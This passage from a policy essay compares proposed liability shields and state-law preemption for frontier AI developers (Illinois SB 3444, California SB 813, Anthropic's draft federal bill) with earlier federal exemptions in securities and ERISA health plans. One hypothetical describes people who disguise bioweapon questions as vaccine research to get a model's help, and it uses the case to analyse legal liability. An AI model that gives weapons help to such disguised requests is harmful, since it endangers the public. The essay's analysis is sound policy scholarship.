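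That explanation is hard to accept, because SB 3444 made plans and reports conditions for immunity but did not require any developer to write them. Without the immunity, almost nothing in the bill would have improved safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both later endorsed SB 315, which included mandatory audits. The Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) status page.

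### California's change from immunity to evidence

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, a bill by California state senator Jerry McNerney, the attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody, the certificate would have been a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The defense would also have covered businesses that used the product.

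The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), an analysis for senators, gave the hypothetical example of a company that buys certified driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, killing a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The committee's staff reasoned that businesses would have a motive not to look for faults, since evidence of what they knew might be used to show intent.

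The committee was equally doubtful about the assessors. They would compete for clients, which would give them a reason to lower their standards. Each would audit its own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not modify an assessor's plan for certifying products. The attorney general could revoke the assessor's designation after a certified model caused significant harm, but this would not compensate the people harmed. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify.

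Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that independent experts could revise safety standards as the technology changed, which a traditional agency would find difficult. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts can already use such standards. In their view, a developer that meets an assessor's good standards can show a jury that it took reasonable care, but victims shouldn't lose their case because of poor standards. This is a strong reply because careful developers would still get much of the reward.

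McNerney made concessions in stages. In April 2025 he agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken due care until the plaintiff produced evidence that it had not. According to a letter from BSA, a software industry group, amendments in August 2026 dropped a planned state commission and the instruction to develop state safety standards, and clarified that no company has to hire an assessor. LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that the Assembly then passed the bill 67–6 and Newsom signed it on September 9.

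The enacted law calls the assessors independent verification organizations, as the FRONTIER Act does, but developers can choose whether to use them. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* finds the phrase unclear but says courts may count an audit in a developer's favor. An audit could also hurt a developer that never fixed a fault the auditor found, because the plaintiff would want the jury to see the report. Some developers may therefore decide that they are safer in court without an audit.

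A companion law, AB 1405, deals with some of the conflicts of interest that worried the committee. Auditors will have to register with the state. They may not evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. The state has until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for approving verification organizations, so developers have no approved assessor to hire yet. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to consider placing such assessors inside frontier companies and having them verify the frameworks that SB 53 requires.

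### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. By early November Anthropic had shared its own draft of such a law with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes the draft, which would require large developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

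The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the same subjects as Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. Because the federal duties would be mandatory, developers would get this relief without signing up. They would probably keep it even if they broke the rules, although the final text could change that.

Anthropic's draft would give developers more protection against the federal government than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model before any court reviewed the merits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

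Anthropic has a particular reason to want this. In June 2026 the government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A judge might have refused the order, but might also be slow to stop a dangerous model.

### Federal testing without an exemption

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 offers developers federal testing but no relief from state law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that the order told agencies to set a classified threshold for "covered frontier models" and to create a voluntary framework for them. Under the framework, agencies would see a model 30 days before its wider release. The White House shortened this window from 90 days in an earlier version after industry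 objected. Developers do not need the government's approval to release a model.

In California, a developer that gives federal testers this access must still publish a framework and report incidents. Participation is also "clearly no guarantee against government intervention," according to Slaughter and May. The government's order to Anthropic came only ten days after Trump signed the executive order. In September, Trump said technology leaders had signed another voluntary accord, this time to "self-police" AI development, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

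Several leading AI developers have agreed to federal testing without getting relief from state law in return. This weakens the main argument for exemptions, which is that they give developers an incentive to accept scrutiny. Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft signed federal agreements for testing before release in the spring of 2026, Transformer reported, and OpenAI had committed to such testing the year before. SB 3444 would have granted immunity from mass-casualty claims in return for an agreement that leading companies were already willing to sign.

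An exemption might still persuade developers to accept tougher conditions, such as published results or a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Voluntary cooperation can also end whenever a company changes its mind. A legislature that offers relief should therefore ask for something companies do not already give. SB 3444 asked for a little more than that by requiring the agreement to let the agency release information about its evaluations of publicly released models.

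### A disaster after a developer followed its plan

Suppose a developer publishes a plan to test how much each model helps with biological weapons, and to release the model if it scores below a limit the developer has chosen. A new model scores below the limit on a test that uses only direct questions, so the developer publishes the result and releases the model. Five months later, a group disguises its questions as vaccine research, gets the help it needs and kills 300 people in Illinois. Experts testify that a careful developer would have tested disguised questions. A jury could find the developer negligent, though probably not reckless.

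Under current law the families can sue, and SB 315 will preserve that right when it takes effect in January 2027. The developer could show the jury that it followed its plan, and the families could argue that the plan was inadequate.

Under SB 3444 the families would lose their claim against the developer because it had published a plan, followed it before release and reported the results, even though it had chosen both the questions and the limit. A federal testing agreement would also have protected the developer, even if the agency had never tested this model. The bill did not require anyone else to pay the families, a problem that insurance rules could address.

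The families could overcome the shield by proving recklessness. It might be enough to show that an employee had warned about disguised questions and managers had released the model anyway. The families would need internal records to prove this, and SB 3444 did not require developers to keep any.

The first version of SB 813 would have been worse for the families in one respect, because even a reckless developer would have had a complete defense if the model was certified on the day of the attack. Under the amended version of April 2025, the expert testimony would probably have defeated the presumption of due care. Under the law as enacted, the developer could offer its audit as evidence and the families could challenge it.

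The RISE Act would not apply, because the killers were not licensed professionals serving clients. Baker Botts describes no immunity from lawsuits in Anthropic's draft, so the families could probably sue under that too. But the federal government might find no violation to punish, since the developer had tested its model and followed its published plan.

### One examiner, missing examiners and the capture charge

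Exemptions could also spare developers from satisfying several examiners on the same subject. The benefit would be small for frameworks, as OpenAI's single document suggests, but larger for audits, which take outsiders' time and require access to confidential systems. California's SB 813 reduces this duplication while keeping the state's own rules. It directs the state to let companies reuse audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, after a check for anything those audits missed.

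CX Today's *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern* reports that OpenAI now favors "reverse federalism," in which states pass similar laws first and Congress later turns them into a national standard.

A single examiner is useful only if it can do the work. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned that a federal proposal depended on evaluation methods, measurements of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist. Developing them would take years, while preemption could take effect immediately, leaving the same kind of gap as Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act. The same objection applies to Anthropic's draft if its preemption begins before the registered evaluators are ready. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying each developer's exemption from state law until an approved evaluator had completed a first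 review of that developer.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the new federal duties themselves. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had dismissed a plan published in November by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry's leading firms shaping regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting costly rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Amodei's plan went further than the draft bill. It would let the government block risky training and would require a waiting period before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

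The usual reply is that the rules would spare small firms. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, so a start-up with a $50 million budget would not be covered. The reply is weaker for a company just over the threshold. If outside review cost $20 million a year, that would be 2% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.1% of a $20 billion one.

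The thresholds also don't prevent another form of capture, in which large firms use a federal law to escape stricter state laws. CSIS found that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. If Congress copied those modest laws and barred states from going further, the largest developers would be protected from stricter rules at little cost.

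SB 3444's size threshold favored big developers. The immunity covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A small company whose $20 million model caused the same disaster would not have been immune from the families' lawsuits, even if it had run the same tests and published the same plan.

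## Securities: companies listed on national exchanges freed from state review

Congress exempted established firms from state rules long before anyone proposed doing so for AI. One of the clearest examples is the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, which stopped states from reviewing new shares and bonds sold by companies listed on the major stock exchanges. The act and later Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules extended the exemption to unlisted companies, including some with no operating history.

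### State approval before 1996

States regulated the sale of securities before the federal government did. Kansas set up a comprehensive system in 1911 and many other states followed, as Judge Henderson recounted in *Lindeen v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2016), a federal appeals court decision about the 1996 act. These statutes are called "blue-sky laws" after promoters whose schemes had no more substance than a patch of sky.

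A company usually had to register an offering with a state before selling there. Many states also conducted merit review, in which a regulator could prohibit a sale it considered unfair, unjust or inequitable. For example, a state could refuse an offering in which the founders had paid 10 cents a share, the public would pay $10, and the founders would keep nearly all the votes, even if the company had disclosed all of this.

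After the 1929 crash, Congress took a different approach in the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies to disclose important information and left investors to judge it. The act also preserved the states' powers, so a company selling in 30 states might have to satisfy the SEC's disclosure rules and the separate criteria of 30 state regulators.

The Uniform Securities Act of 1956, a model for state legislation, already exempted securities listed on an exchange. It did so because exchanges imposed their own protections, according to the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA, 2026), which represents state securities regulators and campaigns against further preemption. States could decline to adopt the exemption or repeal it later, until the 1996 act removed that choice.

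### What the states lost and kept

The conference report on the 1996 act called the dual system "redundant, costly, and ineffective." The preemption clause, section 77r in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, creates a category of "covered securities." For these securities, a state may not:

- require the company to register the securities or get approval to sell them;
- restrict the company's offering documents, or the reports it must file with the SEC (though the state where it is incorporated may still regulate the reports);
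- impose conditions based on the merits of the offering or of the company.

States kept the power to investigate fraud, bring fraud cases, and act against brokers and dealers who break the law. For most covered securities, they can also require copies of the federal filings, charge a fee, and suspend sales if the company doesn't comply. States can't require filings or fees for listed securities.

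| Covered security | What stands in for state review | What a state can require before or after a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on a national exchange | Exchange listing standards, and federal registration and reporting | Nothing |
| Sold privately under Rule 506 | Limits on who may buy | A notice and a fee |
| Sold under Tier 2 of Regulation A | SEC staff clearance, audited accounts and a cap on purchases | A notice and a fee |

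If a listed company sold $500 million of new shares, for example, Massachusetts could not delay the sale or require an extra warning in the prospectus, but it could still sue the company if it lied about its revenue.

The exemption also covers a listed company's other securities if they rank equal to or above its listed shares. Bonds rank above shares, so a listed company can sell unlisted bonds without state review. When an unlisted company sells bonds, some states check whether it earns enough to pay the interest, and may refuse the offering if repayment looks unlikely. Congress in effect accepted a stock listing in place of that check.

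### How a listing became a legal category

A listing is partly a mark of reputation, but a company also has to meet conditions to get one. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq require most directors to be independent, protect shareholders' voting rights and restrict deals with insiders. NASAA points out that states set similar conditions for unlisted real estate funds. The 1996 act therefore replaced the states' judgment about governance with that of the exchanges, whose rules the SEC approves. A listing shows more about a company than the revenue thresholds for AI developers, which measure only size.

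The independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act would act somewhat like exchanges, but developers below the top tier would be freed from state rules without having to hire a verifier.

Congress has since loosened the link between the exemption and the quality of the listing. The 1996 act exempted securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq's National Market System. A listing elsewhere counted only if the SEC found by rule that the exchange's standards were substantially similar to theirs. Congress deleted that test in 2018, so a listing on any national exchange now qualifies if the security is eligible for trading in the national market system. NASAA counts 29 national exchanges. The SEC still approves each exchange's rules, but it no longer has to compare them with the standards that justified the exemption. Exchanges also earn fees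 from the companies they list, which gives them a reason to be lenient, and the assessors in the first version of California's SB 813 would have had a similar incentive.

### Private offerings under Rule 506

The 1996 act also covers securities sold under the SEC's Rule 506, which lets a company raise unlimited money privately without registering the offering. A company formed last week, with no exchange listing or profits, can use the rule. Neither the SEC nor a state approves the offering before the sale.

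The justification is that most buyers must be "accredited investors," and the law presumes that such people can look after themselves. This category includes anyone with a net worth above $1 million, and the SEC's *Staff Report* for fiscal year 2025 puts 13% of the US population in it.

States usually learn about a Rule 506 offering after someone has bought into it. Connecticut, Maine, Massachusetts and Rhode Island require a copy of the federal notice and a fee, typically within 15 days of the first sale in the state, according to National Law Review's *Blue Sky Laws for Private Issuers in New England and Florida*.

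### Regulation A and *Lindeen v. SEC*

Regulation A, which dates from 1936, lets small companies sell securities to the general public with a cheaper filing than full registration. Few companies used it, and in 2012 Congress ordered a study of why and told the SEC to create a version for offerings of up to $50 million. The study found that the cost of complying with state laws was part of the reason.

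An early version of the 2012 act would have preempted state review of any of these offerings sold through a broker or dealer, but legislators dropped the provision after some members warned about fraud. The final act preempted state review only if the company sold the securities on a national exchange or to a "qualified purchaser," a term it left the SEC to define.

In 2015 the SEC defined a qualified purchaser as "any person" who is offered or buys securities in a Tier 2 offering, the larger of the two classes of offering under the new rules. Tier 2 companies must provide audited accounts and file regular reports. Buyers who are not accredited investors may spend no more than 10% of the greater of their annual income or net worth. A person with an income of $60,000 and a net worth of $400,000 could put $40,000 into one offering. The company does not have to verify that the buyer has stayed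 under the limit.

The chief securities regulators of Montana and Massachusetts, Monica Lindeen and William Gavin, sued, arguing that "qualified" must exclude some purchasers. They had good evidence of what Congress expected in 1996. The House committee wrote that qualified purchasers would be "sophisticated investors, capable of protecting themselves," and the Senate committee took a similar view. In 2001 the SEC had proposed limiting the term to accredited investors but never adopted the rule.

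The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the challenge in June 2016. Judge Henderson reasoned that Congress had told the SEC to define the term and had let it use different definitions for different securities, so neither the dictionary nor the committee reports could override that choice. The SEC could treat all Tier 2 buyers as qualified because the audits and the cap protected them. The presumption against preemption did not help the states, since Congress had clearly decided to preempt and left only the scope to the agency. The court also accepted that the SEC could not quantify the costs and benefits because so few companies had used Regulation A.

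The court in *Lindeen* relied on *Chevron*, a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 but recognized that Congress may still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. The outcome might therefore be the same today, though a court would examine the limits of the SEC's authority more closely.

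The case shows a risk in the FRONTIER Act, which would let a federal official use regulation to raise the thresholds at which its duties apply. An agency that controls a definition can exempt more companies from state rules without another vote in Congress, and those companies may lack the qualities that justified the original exemption.

### Money raised and cases brought

In fiscal year 2025, companies other than investment funds raised $378 billion under Rule 506(b), the main form of Rule 506, according to the SEC staff. That was about eight times the $47 billion they raised in initial public offerings. Investment funds raised another $1.9 trillion under Rule 506(b), according to Freewritings' *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* (2026). The largest US market for new companies' securities is thus one where no regulator reviews offerings in advance. These totals don't show how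 much of the money companies would have raised anyway under state review.

Regulation A produced $1.2 billion, less than a third of 1% of the Rule 506(b) total for operating companies. State review was probably not the main obstacle. Even without state review of Tier 2, a company that can find accredited investors has little reason to pay for audits and wait for SEC staff review.

State regulators reported 152 investigations and 47 enforcement actions over Rule 506(b) offerings in 2024, out of 1,183 actions of all kinds (NASAA, 2025). The 47 actions seem few relative to the sums raised, which could mean that fraud is rare or that regulators seldom find it. States no longer see these offerings in advance, so they depend heavily on complaints and tips.

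Comparisons over time are also unreliable. NASAA reported more than 250 state actions involving Rule 506 and related exemptions in 2010, which would suggest a steep fall since then. But according to JD Supra's *Enforcing Form D Filings*, a lawyer who checked the 12 orders from Arkansas found that all of them alleged a late notice filing and none alleged fraud. State actions of all kinds fell from 2,202 in 2020 (NASAA 2021) to 1,036 in 2025 (NASAA, *Enforcement Statistics*). Preemption is unlikely to explain that drop, because the main exemptions were in place throughout.

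Suing after a fraud can also come too late for the victims. In a 2024 case, Maryland regulators pursued sellers who had taken at least $25 million from at least 585 investors, mostly in Nigerian and Cameroonian immigrant communities. The sellers filed for bankruptcy, and the state settled for a $17.2 million penalty, which it deferred. The sellers had ignored the registration rules, so advance review would not have stopped them either.

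### What federal disclosure did not replace

Federal disclosure gives investors information about a company's finances and risks, and investors can sue if it is false. It replaced much of the states' checking of offering documents for accuracy. It did not replace merit review, because the SEC has no general power to stop an offering whose terms are unfair but fully disclosed. The SEC also does not decide whether a company selling bonds can repay them.

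The SEC proposed in May 2026 to end state review of all registered offerings, listed or not. It would again do so by redefining "qualified purchaser," this time to include anyone offered securities in a registered offering. Alston & Bird (2026) expect the greatest savings to go to unlisted real estate funds and business development companies, which mostly lend to small and mid-sized firms. NASAA notes that these funds are not struggling start-ups, since the publicly offered ones together held about $416 billion at the end of 2025. The comment period closed on July 27, and it was still uncertain whether the SEC would adopt the change, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform*.

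NASAA's best evidence against the proposal comes from two frauds. In one, the SEC registered several offerings by United Development Funding, a group of real estate funds, between 2006 and 2014. Ohio's regulators noticed warning signs in the group's documents and financial statements and declined to register the offerings. NASAA says the group was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The fraud harmed about 30,000 people, none of them in Ohio.

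After the SEC cleared an offering by iCap, a real estate company, Washington State rejected it because regulators determined that iCap could not make the payments it promised. In February 2026 the state accused iCap of running a Ponzi scheme and said it had raised $250 million. iCap had allegedly sold securities under federal exemptions before it tried to register. If those were Rule 506 offerings, Washington had no power to review them.

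These cases show that some state reviewers caught what the SEC missed, but NASAA chose them to support its argument. Ohio's refusal did not protect investors elsewhere, so state review stopped the fraud only where a regulator examined the offering closely. NASAA also cites a study of 140 unlisted real estate funds that lagged listed ones by at least $59.2 billion, largely because of high upfront fees and conflicts of interest. States could review such funds, which suggests merit review often let poor terms through.

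The cost of state review is uncertain too, and the SEC said it had no data to estimate it. Ohio's regulators put the cost at no more than 1% of the amount offered for the average fund of these types. NASAA calls that minimal, but 1% of a $1 billion offering is $10 million, and Ohio's estimate leaves out the cost of delay.

A bill in Congress, the Restoring the Secondary Trading Market Act, would extend federal preemption in securities by barring states from restricting off-exchange trading in the shares of any company that makes specified current information public. Disclosure would be a weaker substitute for state regulation in AI than in securities, because an investor can read a prospectus and decline to buy, while someone harmed by a cyberattack carried out with an AI model has no such choice, however good the developer's published framework was.

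Federal disclosure also depends on someone reading the documents. The SEC aims to give each reporting company some review at least once every three years. According to a Government Accountability Office report cited by NASAA, the SEC lost about 18% of its staff in a single year, and one supervisor's team had its target for disclosure reviews cut by 20%. The federal ban on state review applies no matter how few reviewers the SEC has. The FRONTIER Act's preemption of state law would likewise remain in force if Congress later cut the budget of the office that reads developers' reports.

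## Health plans: self-funded employers freed from state insurance rules

State insurance departments license health insurers and check that they hold enough money to pay claims. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law on pensions and other job benefits, frees employers from those rules if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. An employer can claim this exemption without showing anyone that it can pay.

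### ERISA's three clauses

Congress passed ERISA mainly because it was worried about the solvency of pension plans, according to GAO's *Employer-Based Health Plans* (1995), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. But the act also covers health plans. Three clauses in the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* determine which state laws apply to them:

- The preemption clause displaces state laws that "relate to any employee benefit plan."
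- The saving clause preserves state laws that regulate insurance, banking or securities.
- The "deemer" clause bars a state from treating, or "deeming," an employee benefit plan as an insurer in order to apply those laws to it.

Massachusetts, for example, required health coverage to include minimum mental health benefits. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the state enforce this rule against insurance companies, because the saving clause protects insurance laws. The state had never tried to enforce it against employers that paid claims themselves, which the deemer clause would have prevented.

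Congress did not explain the deemer clause, but Justice John Paul Stevens suggested a reason for it in his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990). Under state insurance codes, an employer that paid claims directly would have had to set up what amounted to an insurance company, with prescribed capital, approved premiums and premium taxes, which would have made paying directly pointless. While Congress was considering ERISA, a Missouri trial court ruled that a self-funded plan could not pay benefits until it met the state's licensing requirements for insurers. A higher court reversed that ruling in 1974.

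Wooten (2014), in *A Legislative and Political History of ERISA Preemption, Part 4*, finds that doubts about whether the deemer clause would work by itself appear to have been a major reason the preemption clause was written so broadly.

### *FMC Corp. v. Holliday*

Cynthia Holliday was 15 when she was seriously injured in a car accident in Pennsylvania in 1987. Her treatment cost more than $178,000, according to the trial court's ruling (Bloch, *Memorandum Opinion*). Her father worked for FMC Corporation, whose self-funded health plan paid part of the bill. The family sued the driver and settled. FMC sought reimbursement from the settlement, as the plan's terms allowed, but Pennsylvania law barred health plans from recovering money from car accident victims' settlements.

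The Supreme Court ruled for FMC, 7–1. The Pennsylvania law related to an employee benefit plan, so the preemption clause covered it. It also regulated insurance, so the saving clause would normally have preserved it. But the deemer clause exempted self-funded plans from state insurance regulation, so Pennsylvania could apply its law only to insurers.

Suppose two Pennsylvania workers suffer the same injury in the same crash. Each worker's health plan pays $60,000 in medical bills, and each worker settles with the driver for $100,000. The worker whose employer bought insurance keeps all of it, because state law bars the insurer from claiming repayment, but the worker whose employer self-funds may have to repay $60,000 and keep only $40,000. Many workers would not expect this, since GAO found in 1995 that employees often don't know which kind of plan they have.

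The majority reasoned that differing state rules would make national plans less efficient, and that employers might respond by cutting benefits. Stevens answered that workers have no apparent reason to want different rules for self-funded and insured plans. Uniformity is a sensible reason to exempt an employer with plants in 20 states, but it does not justify giving the same exemption to an employer that operates only in Pennsylvania.

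The justices did not disagree about solvency rules, which make an insurer keep enough money to pay claims. A group representing state legislatures had urged the Court to read the deemer clause as covering only laws on insurance as a business, such as licensing and capital requirements, and Stevens took a similar view. Even that narrower reading would have exempted self-funded plans from solvency rules.

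Courts have since narrowed ERISA preemption in some respects, but self-funded plans still have strong protection. According to BenefitsLink (2026), a federal appeals court held in April 2026 that ERISA preempts state pharmacy network laws as applied to these plans.

### What took the place of state solvency rules

ERISA imposes federal duties on self-funded and insured plans alike. Plans must report each year to the Labor Department, give members information about their benefits, and provide a way to appeal denied claims. Anyone who controls a plan or its assets is a fiduciary, who must run the plan prudently and only for the benefit of its members.

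However, GAO noted that ERISA does not require employers to set aside money for expected health claims. The act's funding standards apply to pension plans, according to the Department of Labor. Fiduciaries must handle a health plan's money carefully, but that duty does not require employers to fund the plan in advance. Most self-funded employers have no separate fund and pay claims from their general assets. If such an employer went bankrupt owing $3 million in medical bills, its workers would have no insurer or required reserve to turn to.

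Federal law also has no wealth or size test for self-funding, whereas trucking firms need federal approval to self-insure. In practice, mostly large employers self-fund. In 2023, 74% of employers with 500 or more workers had self-insured plans, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 499, according to Word & Brown's *Self-Insured Health Plan Market Tilted Toward Large Employers In 2023* (2024). Large employers can better predict their yearly claims and have more money to cover a bad year, but no official checks their predictions or their funds.

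### Stop-loss insurance

A small employer can get the exemption without taking on much risk by buying stop-loss insurance, which covers claims above a set amount. An employer with 40 workers might pay the first $10,000 of each worker's bills every year and insure the rest. If one worker needed $300,000 of cancer treatment, the insurer would reimburse the employer $290,000. The insurer would bear nearly all the risk, as it would under an ordinary health policy, but state rules on benefits would not apply to the plan.

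Stop-loss insurance usually covers the employer, so if the employer fails, a worker with unpaid bills may have no claim on the insurer. The Labor Department warned small businesses that such coverage "often protects only the issuer, not the insured individuals."

GAO reported in 1995 that self-funded plans covered 32% of participants at private establishments with fewer than 100 employees in 1992, up from 28% in 1990. States argued that plans with extensive stop-loss coverage closely resembled ordinary insurance, and some states were trying to regulate them. Among employers with 100 to 499 workers, the share that self-insured fell from 37% to 32% in the latest figures Word & Brown reported. Some benefits consultants had expected small and midsize employers to self-insure to escape upheaval in the insurance market under the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

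### The 1983 reversal

Small firms could also pool their money to provide employee benefits through a multiple-employer arrangement. Promoters claimed that these arrangements were ERISA plans and therefore exempt from state law. In the early 1980s Congress heard that many arrangements did not meet state solvency requirements or pay medical claims, according to GAO official McDonald (1991) in *States Need More Department of Labor Help to Regulate Multiple Employer Welfare*. An official quoted in *Multiple Employer Trust Regulation*, a law review article, said that the operators had used ERISA to set federal and state authorities against each other.

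These arrangements were riskier than a single employer's plan. Many charged less than ordinary insurers and did too little to check members' health, so they attracted people with high medical costs. *Multiple Employer Welfare Arrangements* (Leibowitz, Damberg and Eyre, 1992) concludes that the features that appealed to price-sensitive buyers also contributed to the high failure rate.

Congress amended ERISA in January 1983 to let states regulate the solvency of these arrangements again. If a licensed insurer guarantees all the benefits, a state can still require the arrangement to maintain specified reserves and contributions. If the benefits are not fully insured, the state can apply any insurance law that is consistent with ERISA.

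| Arrangement | State insurance law that applies | Who can require reserves |
|---|---|---|
| One employer buys a policy | Insurance law, applied to the insurer | The state |
| One employer pays claims itself | None | Nobody |
| Multiple-employer plan, fully insured | Rules on reserves and contributions | The state |
| Multiple-employer plan, not fully insured | Any consistent with ERISA | The state |
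| Multiple-employer plan, not fully insured, with a federal exemption | Rules on reserves and contributions | The state |

The last row covers arrangements that the Labor Secretary exempts from state insurance law. The exemption cannot cover state reserve requirements. A similar clause in a federal AI law would let states keep financial-responsibility rules, which no federal official could waive, while Congress displaced their disclosure and audit rules.

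Some arrangements failed even though states could regulate their solvency. Some states set weaker standards for them than for ordinary insurers, such as low cash surplus requirements. Sunkist Growers, a licensed arrangement in California that covered 23,000 people, became insolvent in 2001. A New Jersey arrangement for car dealers that covered 20,000 people became insolvent in 2002 with $15 million in unpaid bills, according to Claims Journal (2004). Members also had no guaranty fund, which pays claims when an ordinary insurer fails.

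### Unpaid claims after 1983

Multiple-employer arrangements had left at least 398,000 people with more than $123 million in unpaid claims since 1988, according to GAO's *Employee Benefits* (1992). By 2002 the problem more often involved fraud. GAO's *Private Health Insurance* (2004) counted 144 unauthorized sellers of health coverage between 2000 and 2002, which covered more than 200,000 policyholders and left at least $252 million in claims unpaid. Authorities had recovered about 21% of that money by 2003.

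These figures mostly concern arrangements that states could regulate but that made false or doubtful claims to be exempt, so they don't measure how often large employers' self-funded plans fail to pay. About 80% of the sellers in the 2004 report presented themselves as associations, employee leasing firms, unions, single-employer plans or some combination of these.

The exemption helped them by causing delay. Eighty percent of states told GAO in the 1991 survey that arrangements had claimed federal preemption. Thirteen states had to go to court to resolve whether the claims were valid, and officials said the states won almost every case. Officials in one state said some operators made the claim to gain time and collect more premiums. Florida and South Carolina asked the Labor Department in the fall of 1990 whether particular claims were valid and still had no answer the following June.

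Congress also considered a 1991 House bill that would have let some of these arrangements replace state insurance regulation with federal certification if they held required reserves and bought insurance for claims above a set amount. Most exemptions offered to AI developers require safety plans or testing, whereas this bill would have required the ability to pay claims. McDonald questioned whether the Labor Department could run the system without more resources and said the bill needed sanctions for arrangements that broke its rules. The bill did not become law.

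### Whether federal reports gave warning in time

The Labor Department hoped to use the annual reports it already collected from benefit plans to give states a list of multiple-employer arrangements. McDonald told Congress in 1991 that the effort failed because the reports were incomplete and inaccurate. Over 70% of states said they could not enforce their funding and disclosure standards in advance, because they learned of an arrangement only when somebody complained.

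The Department of Labor asked Congress for a registration system in 1990 and 1991 without success. Congress authorized annual filings in 1996, and the department made the first ones due in May 2000 (Department of Labor, 2000), eight years after GAO had recommended a way to help states identify these arrangements. But the stated purpose of the filings was to check compliance with recent health care laws, not to monitor solvency.

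GAO's 2003 survey of the states covered 2000 through 2002, the first years of the new system. States made 288 reports of unauthorized sellers, and some companies were reported by several states. Consumer complaints contributed to 164 of the reports and information from the Labor Department to 49. By the time someone complained, the seller was sometimes close to bankruptcy and had few assets left.

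A company called Employers Mutual shows how the federal and state systems compared in speed:

1. In January 2001 it began selling coverage through 16 associations it had created. One of its principals allegedly set prices by averaging rates from the internet and reducing them.
2. In June, Nevada ordered it to stop because it had no insurance license.
3. In August, Florida ordered it to stop selling there, although the state had found no evidence of late or unpaid claims.
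4. In November, Nevada seized its bank accounts in the state.
5. In December, the Labor Department persuaded a federal court to freeze the assets of the people who ran it.

Nevada and Florida could act early because they only had to show that Employers Mutual lacked a license. The Labor Department had to show that someone had probably violated ERISA, which can take months when records are poor. But a state order applied only within that state, and Employers Mutual went on collecting premiums elsewhere until October. It took in about $16 million, paid about $4.8 million in claims and left more than $24 million unpaid. A court-appointed manager had recovered $1.9 million by February 2004, but only $0.3 million remained after claims processing and legal costs.

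Annual reports for ordinary self-funded plans are also slow. A calendar-year plan has seven months after the year ends to file and can get another two and a half, according to the insurance broker The Horton Group's *2024 Deadlines*. If an employer stopped paying claims in February 2023, its report for that year might not reach the government until October 2024. Plans with fewer than 100 members that pay claims from the employer's general assets don't have to file. The Department of Labor's *Annual Report on Self-Insured Group Health Plans* (2025), which counts about 48,700 self-insured plans covering nearly 39 million participants, relies on statistics for 2021 and 2022.

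States could not easily fill these gaps, because ERISA also preempts state rules that require plans to report data. GAO said in 1995 that this was one reason nobody could accurately measure the growth of self-funding. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect if federal reports on AI developers were late or incomplete, since it would displace the states' own incident reports.

The Affordable Care Act gave the Labor Department stronger powers. Multiple-employer arrangements must now register before they operate in a state, under rules that took effect in April 2013, and the department publishes a searchable registry. According to the Department of Labor (2013), the Labor Secretary can immediately order an arrangement to stop if fraud is apparent, and can seize its assets if there is probable cause to believe it is in a financially hazardous condition. The change came 30 years after Congress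 returned solvency regulation to the states. Operators can still fail to register, but state officials can now check the registry before any bills go unpaid.

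## Mortgage lending: national banks freed from state lending laws

When a federal regulator freed national banks from state mortgage laws in 2004, federal examiners already watched the banks' finances closely, whereas nobody checked whether a self-funded employer could pay its workers' medical bills. The foreclosure crisis that followed left records on millions of loans, so economists could compare exempt lenders with lenders that still had to obey state law.

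### State laws against abusive mortgages

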